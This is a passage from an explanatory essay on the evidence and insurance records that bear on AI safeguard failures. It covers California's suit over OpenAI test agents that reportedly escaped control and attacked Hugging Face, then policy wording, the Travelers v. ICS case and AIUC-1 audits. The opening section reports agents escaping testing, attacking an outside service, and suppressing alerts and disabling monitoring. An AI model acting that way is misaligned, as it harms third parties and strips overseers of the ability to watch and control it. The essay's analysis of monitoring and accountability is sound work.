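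According to the complaint, however, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack, days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a slightly different account, based on a presentation by OpenAI. In this account, OpenAI investigated internally, contacted Hugging Face to have its credentials revoked, and only then found out that it was responsible for the attack.

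These accounts can all be broadly true, because OpenAI might have known in May that its models could reach the internet, suspected in June that they were misusing someone else's service, and learned of this particular attack only in July. The state can argue that the attack was foreseeable without proving that OpenAI knew about Hugging Face in June. It would gain more from showing who read the June alert and what that person was able to stop.

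| Disputed point | Most useful record | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI knew that models had escaped | Messages from late May and the handling of the 27 June alert | OpenAI |
| When OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face | Messages between the two companies | Both |
| Whether the promised monitoring was running | Monitoring logs for each test, including outages | OpenAI |
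| How many times OpenAI lost control | A complete incident list with a fixed definition | OpenAI, and for some incidents the victims |
| Whether OpenAI complied with the subpoenas | The demands, and a dated list of what OpenAI handed over | OpenAI and the state |

Outside reviewers have covered only part of this period. OpenAI asked the independent groups METR and Redwood Research to examine 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report may be excellent evidence on that week, but the warnings that bear most on what OpenAI should have prevented came earlier.

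The dispute over monitoring also depends on what OpenAI promised. According to a summary in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous, robust monitoring required by its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can use the 27 June alert to show that some monitoring was running, while the state can use it to argue that an alert provides little protection if nobody acts on it.

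A lack of alerts on other days would be weak evidence that nothing happened. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A network log on a machine that the agents could not reach would be stronger evidence. Such a log would be harder to obtain if the monitor was itself an AI system on the same infrastructure. METR has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

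The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, at least 54 were not disclosed publicly. But the figures may not be comparable, because one attack by hundreds of agents could count as a single incident or as hundreds of losses of control. The difference would mean little unless the state and OpenAI agreed on a definition.

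OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. In this reply, he did not explain the difference between 80 and 27 or say which monitoring was running in June.

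The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. The state served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. It alleges OpenAI supplied mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta also accused the company of failing to give details of dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. A judge could compare the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over and decide whether its redactions were justified.

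The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 54 undisclosed incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $270,000. It could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each person misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than a $270,000 penalty.

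Bernard and Hendrix report that the states behind the eight October suits also accuse OpenAI of failing to fulfil a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. This may be the pledge of July 2023, when OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. If so, OpenAI could argue that the states sued too early, because the four years end in July 2027. Records of computing use since 2023 would show whether OpenAI had any realistic chance of keeping the promise.

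### Do good records help the company?

Good records help a company whose safeguards usually work. Suppose it faces 100 similar claims, and the safeguard ran properly in 90 of them. Without records, courts cannot tell which 90 those are, and they find against the company in 40 cases. With records, it loses only the 10 in which the safeguard failed. But if the safeguard ran properly in only 50, records would increase its losses from 40 to 50.

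On these assumptions, a company gains from keeping records if its safeguards fail in a smaller share of cases than it would lose without records. A presumption against companies that cannot produce evidence would increase the share they lose. If a company without records would lose 80 of the 100 cases, it would gain from keeping records even if its safeguard failed half the time.

The model is crude, since a company can win even if its safeguard failed, or lose even if the safeguard ran. It also leaves out records of what the company knew. A log of ignored warnings may lose a company the case and lead to punitive damages, so lawyers may advise it to write down less. Rule 37(e) does not prevent this, because it penalises losing existing information but does not require anyone to record more. The EU directive has a similar weakness if a company never logged which version each user had.

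Investigating an accident can also create evidence against the company. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's admissions, and Bonta has used the company's published findings about monitoring against it. A less thorough investigation might have given the state less to quote. Rule 407 offers only limited protection because many US courts treat a report on what went wrong as separate from the repair that follows.

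Still, OpenAI probably wouldn't have gained much by staying silent about an attack that Hugging Face had seen on its own servers. Tesla's experience suggests that a missing file can also harm a company, especially if an opponent finds it. Companies are most tempted to avoid keeping records when nobody outside has a copy, as with most logs of a chatbot's classifier.

US aviation law offers a possible compromise. Claimants in a damages suit cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident, but they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's analysis of its own failures while still giving the court access to its logs, alerts and deployment records. Companies would have less reason to avoid investigating their failures, but the law would have to separately require them to keep the logs.

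## What can insurers do with these records?

A company that has to pay damages will usually ask its insurer to cover them. This gives the insurer its own reasons to examine what the company said about its safeguards. The insurer could also have examined those statements before it sold the policy.

### The dates in a policy

Suppose the invented company has one-year liability cover. A *claims-made* policy, common in professional and cyber insurance, covers claims first made during the policy year, but usually excludes those arising from mistakes made before a *retroactive date*. An *occurrence* policy, common in general liability insurance, covers injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the claim comes much later.

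| Date | Invented value | Why it matters | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 10 January 2026 | The company's answers should be true when it signs | Settings and deployment records from that day, with an outside timestamp |
| Start of cover | 1 February 2026 | The company may have to correct answers that have since become false | The same records from this day |
| Retroactive date | 1 February 2025 | A claims-made policy may not cover earlier mistakes | Dated training and release records |
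| Event | 3 March 2026 | It determines which occurrence policy applies, and whether the company was meeting its conditions | Attestation report and runtime log |
| Claim | 20 May 2026 | It determines which claims-made policy applies | A dated copy of the family's letter |

If the family blames training data that the company chose in December 2024, the insurer might argue that the policy doesn't cover the mistake because it came before the retroactive date.

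### An answer on a form or a promise for the year

An answer in an application describes the facts when the company signs it. If the answer was false and mattered to the insurer's decision, the insurer may be able to *rescind* the policy, or treat it as if it had never existed. In Illinois, even an honest mistake can be enough. A *continuing condition* is a promise to keep something true, such as running the classifier all year. If the company breaks that promise in March, the answer it signed in January may still have been true, and the insurer would normally dispute a claim, not the whole policy.

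The insurer needs a reliable snapshot from January to check the January answer, but it needs a continuous record to check the condition, because four quarterly snapshots leave 361 days uncovered. A condition that the classifier must run "at all times" would be unreasonably strict, since even a classifier that runs 99.9% of the time is off for almost nine hours a year. A better condition would limit the length of each outage and require the company to log it.

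English law is more lenient toward policyholders, unless a business policy clearly provides otherwise. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if a false answer was neither deliberate nor reckless and the insurer would only have charged more had it known the truth, it can reduce its payment in proportion to the missing premium. If the company breaks a continuing promise, its cover is normally suspended until it fixes the breach. The insurer also cannot use a breach to avoid paying if the breach could not have made the actual loss more likely. A log showing when the classifier came back on could therefore determine whether the insurer has to pay.

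### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020. The hackers got in with an administrator's username and password. *Multifactor authentication* (MFA) guards against this by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

ICS then applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), ICS disclosed the attack and said that it had improved its security. Its president signed the application and a separate statement on MFA in March 2022. The law firm Reed Smith describes the statement as broad. In it, ICS said that it required MFA for email, remote access, servers and other parts of its network. The $1 million policy began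 on 4 April.

In May, ransomware hit ICS again, this time on its servers. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS "only used MFA to protect its firewall", the barrier between its network and the internet. On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy and declare that it owed ICS nothing for any claim. It argued that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth.

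The two sides settled 51 days later, on 26 August. Insurance Journal reported that they filed an agreement that the policy was void "from its inception" and covered no past, present or future claims. Each side paid its own costs, and the dismissal prevented Travelers from suing again over the same matter. There was no trial, so no court found that ICS had lied or even that its statement was false. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* had predicted that a judgment would set a precedent, but the agreement set none.

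An investigation after the May attack shows most directly how ICS's network was set up in May. The signed statement dated from March, so Travelers would have needed evidence about the network in March if the case had gone to trial. A timestamped export of the login settings from the day of signing would have been the best evidence for whichever side was right.

Travelers itself said that ICS used MFA, but only on its firewall. It could allege a false statement because its form asked about email, servers and other systems separately. If the form had asked only "Do you use MFA?", ICS could have defended answering "yes". Questions about an AI safeguard need the same detail. An insurer that asks whether a company screens messages for self-harm should also ask which release it runs, on which interfaces, for which languages and at what threshold.

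### Exclusions for generative AI

Until recently most liability policies did not mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers absorbed AI losses under ordinary policies, an arrangement that lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wordings for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives descriptions from ISO's parent company, Verisk:

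- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, such as libel.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work.

By April, five large insurers, including Travelers, Chubb and AIG, had filed to use these forms or their own versions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. These records don't establish the title's claim, because an insurer that has filed an exclusion still has to attach it to a policy. A lawyer Jergler interviewed thought nobody would know how widely insurers were using the forms until renewals came in.

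If the invented company's general liability policy included CG 40 47, the classifier's records would probably not help. The user was talking to a generative chatbot, so the insurer could refuse the family's claim no matter how well version 2.3 had worked.

Records could matter more where it is unclear whether AI was involved. ISO's definition covers trained systems "with the ability to create content or responses", so it may exclude a classifier that only returns a score. Rosanes describes a possible claim in which AI output from a workplace safety investigation contributes to a worker's injury. The claim might still be covered if a log showed that an employee wrote the faulty advice without AI, but it might not be if the log showed that a chatbot wrote the first draft, because "arising out of" can be read very broadly.

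Other kinds of policy are less settled. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market split on AI cover, with no clear standard. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are unsure whether an autonomous AI system fits their definition of an attacker.

### Policies written for AI failures

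Buyers who lose this cover may struggle to replace it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no *admitted* product (one sold by a state-licensed insurer under state rules) filled the gap. Specialist policies exist, but they are usually narrow and can have low limits, according to Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that aims to supply insurers with evidence on AI risk (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton, 2026).

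The startup Armilla offers one such policy through insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. It covers legal fees and compensation when a chatbot's mistakes harm customers. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a discount that did not exist. Armilla said its policy would have applied if the chatbot's performance had fallen significantly below expectations.

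A policy that pays out when a model's performance falls below an agreed level needs a record of what the parties expected. Suppose version 2.3 of a model catches 350 of 500 test messages (70%) when cover starts, and the insurer pays if the rate falls below 60%. After a loss, both sides need the same 500 messages, the hash of the model originally tested, and a comparable result from around the date of the loss. Otherwise the company could choose a harder test to show a decline, or the insurer could choose an easier one to deny it.

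### What an AIUC-1 audit checks

The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells insurance for AI agents and publishes a standard for them, AIUC-1. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that systems that pass the AIUC-1 audit could get better insurance terms, as drivers do for having airbags. The voice software company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy backed by the standard, after a certification that involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks (Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*).

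Outside auditors assess the company's controls, and AIUC tests the system itself and issues the certificate. A certificate lasts 12 months, with tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The July 2026 text of the standard, which accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, separates what controls "should" include from what they "may" include:

| Record or check | Status in AIUC-1 |
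|---|---|
| Logs of inputs, processing steps and outputs | Should |
| Log storage with "appropriate" retention periods | Should |
| Approval of changes such as removing a guardrail | Should |
| Outside tests for harmful outputs, at least quarterly | Should |
| Tamper-evident logs that reveal gaps and reordering | May |
| Signed models and software | May |

The records that would be hardest to falsify are therefore optional. An earlier version of the logging control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, had a check every 12 months, and the typical evidence was a screenshot. A screenshot of the logging settings can show that logging was on when somebody took it, but not that it was on for the rest of the year.

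The certificate's scope matters as much as ICS's did. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser points out that the vendor chooses both the agent to be certified and the auditor. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies that were paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents. That is a real incentive to be strict, though a young company might still put growth first. AIUC acknowledges that certificates do not show that a particular deployment is properly configured.

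### Do insurers ask for anything stronger?

Insurers still rely mostly on questionnaires. Forrester reported that insurers commonly asked yes/no questions in 2022 without requiring continuing evidence, although cyber insurance in Japan already involved monitoring requirements. In December 2026, *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) still described cyber applications as self-assessments. No insurer appears to have published a general requirement for outside timestamps, signed build provenance or attestation reports. AIUC's quarterly tests are more frequent than a yearly audit but not continuous.

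Hinton reports a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders by the security company RSA. Among those extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organisation, 49% reported an incident involving an agent, compared with 17% of the least confident. This suggests that an insurer should not give a discount for confidence. It does not prove that the confidence is misplaced, because companies may have become more confident after improving their controls in response to an incident. RSA's chief executive, Greg Nelson, wants insurers to ask for each agent's activity logs and for tests, backed by logs, of how fast a company can cut off an agent's access. RSA sells security products, so it would benefit from such demands.

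Insurers may also need to change the questions they ask. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that standard cyber controls, such as MFA, would not have helped in 329 of them. The count reflects one person's judgment and leaves out incidents that never became public, but the main point is plausible because MFA can show who logged in, not whether a chatbot's answer was safe.

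### A classifier that covered only the app

Suppose a tutoring firm builds an app on the invented company's model through the developer interface. Requests made through that interface can bypass the safeguards in the company's own app. A student comes to harm after a conversation in the tutoring app on 12 April 2026, and the family sues. The logs show that version 2.3 scored every message in the company's app that day, but they contain no entries for the tutoring app.

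The outcome depends on what the company told or promised its insurer:

| Wording | Was it true? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Application: "We use a classifier to detect signs of self-harm" | Yes, at least for the app | The insurer would struggle to rescind |
| Application: "We screen all messages that reach our model" | No, if the gap already existed in January | Possible rescission, or a smaller payment in England |
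| Condition: "We will run the classifier in our app" | Yes | No breach, so cover depends on the other terms |
| Condition: "We will run the classifier on every interface" | Not on 12 April | The insurer may refuse this claim, but the policy probably continues |

The missing log entries do not prove that the classifier was off on the developer interface, because the company might have run it there without logging it. The routing settings and their history would be better evidence. The insurer could also have sent 20 test messages through each interface before selling the policy, at almost no cost.

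The gap also affects the premium. Suppose the insurer expects claims to cost $100 per million messages with the classifier and $250 without it, and the company handles a billion messages a year. If the classifier checked every message, the expected cost would be $100,000. If 20% of messages come through the developer interface and go unchecked, the expected cost is 800 × $100 + 200 × $250 = $130,000. If premiums are proportional to expected costs and the insurer assumed every message was checked, the company paid 77% of the right premium. Under the English rule for honest mistakes, the insurer could reduce a $1 million payment to about $769,000.

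### Would better records be worth the cost?

Good records could reduce arguments over claims. It can be hard to decide whether repeated errors by an AI tool count as one claim or many, as Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan note on the law firm Slaughter and May's blog. Suppose a wrongly set threshold in an AI tool harms 20 users, who claim $60,000 each, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit for each claim. If the insurer treats them as one claim, it pays $1 million. If it treats them as 20, it pays $10,000 on each, or $200,000 in total. A settings history that traced all 20 to one change would support treating them as one claim, though the answer would still depend on the policy's wording.

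Better pricing will take longer because insurers have little loss history. Suppose that each year 2% of companies without a verified classifier make a claim, compared with 1% of those with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an insurer would need about 2,300 companies in each group for a year. With 230 in each, it would need ten years, and the models would have changed by then. Until insurers have that much data, any discount for verified safeguards would rest mostly on judgement. A fault in a widely used model could also affect many policyholders at once, so even several years with few claims would not show that the risk was low.

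Checking also costs money. Fin estimates that AIUC-1 certification takes 4 to 10 weeks, and an insurer that wanted to read attestation reports would need staff who understand them. The expense may make sense for a $50 million policy but hardly for one with a $5,000 premium. For small companies, precise questions and a short test through each interface would probably catch the largest gaps.

Policyholders have good reason to hesitate before sharing logs with an insurer, because the insurer may later use them to refuse a claim. People suing the policyholder might also obtain copies from the insurer, which gives the policyholder another reason to record less. Receiving the logs is also risky for the insurer. If it could see that a policyholder's developer interface had no classifier and kept the premium anyway, it might lose its right to rescind the policy. Some insurers may therefore prefer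 not to receive continuous records.

Like a regulator, the insurer could hold only a daily hash of the logs until somebody makes a claim. The insurer and the company could also agree that an honest error found in the logs would raise the next premium but not void the policy, so the company would risk less by keeping a complete log.
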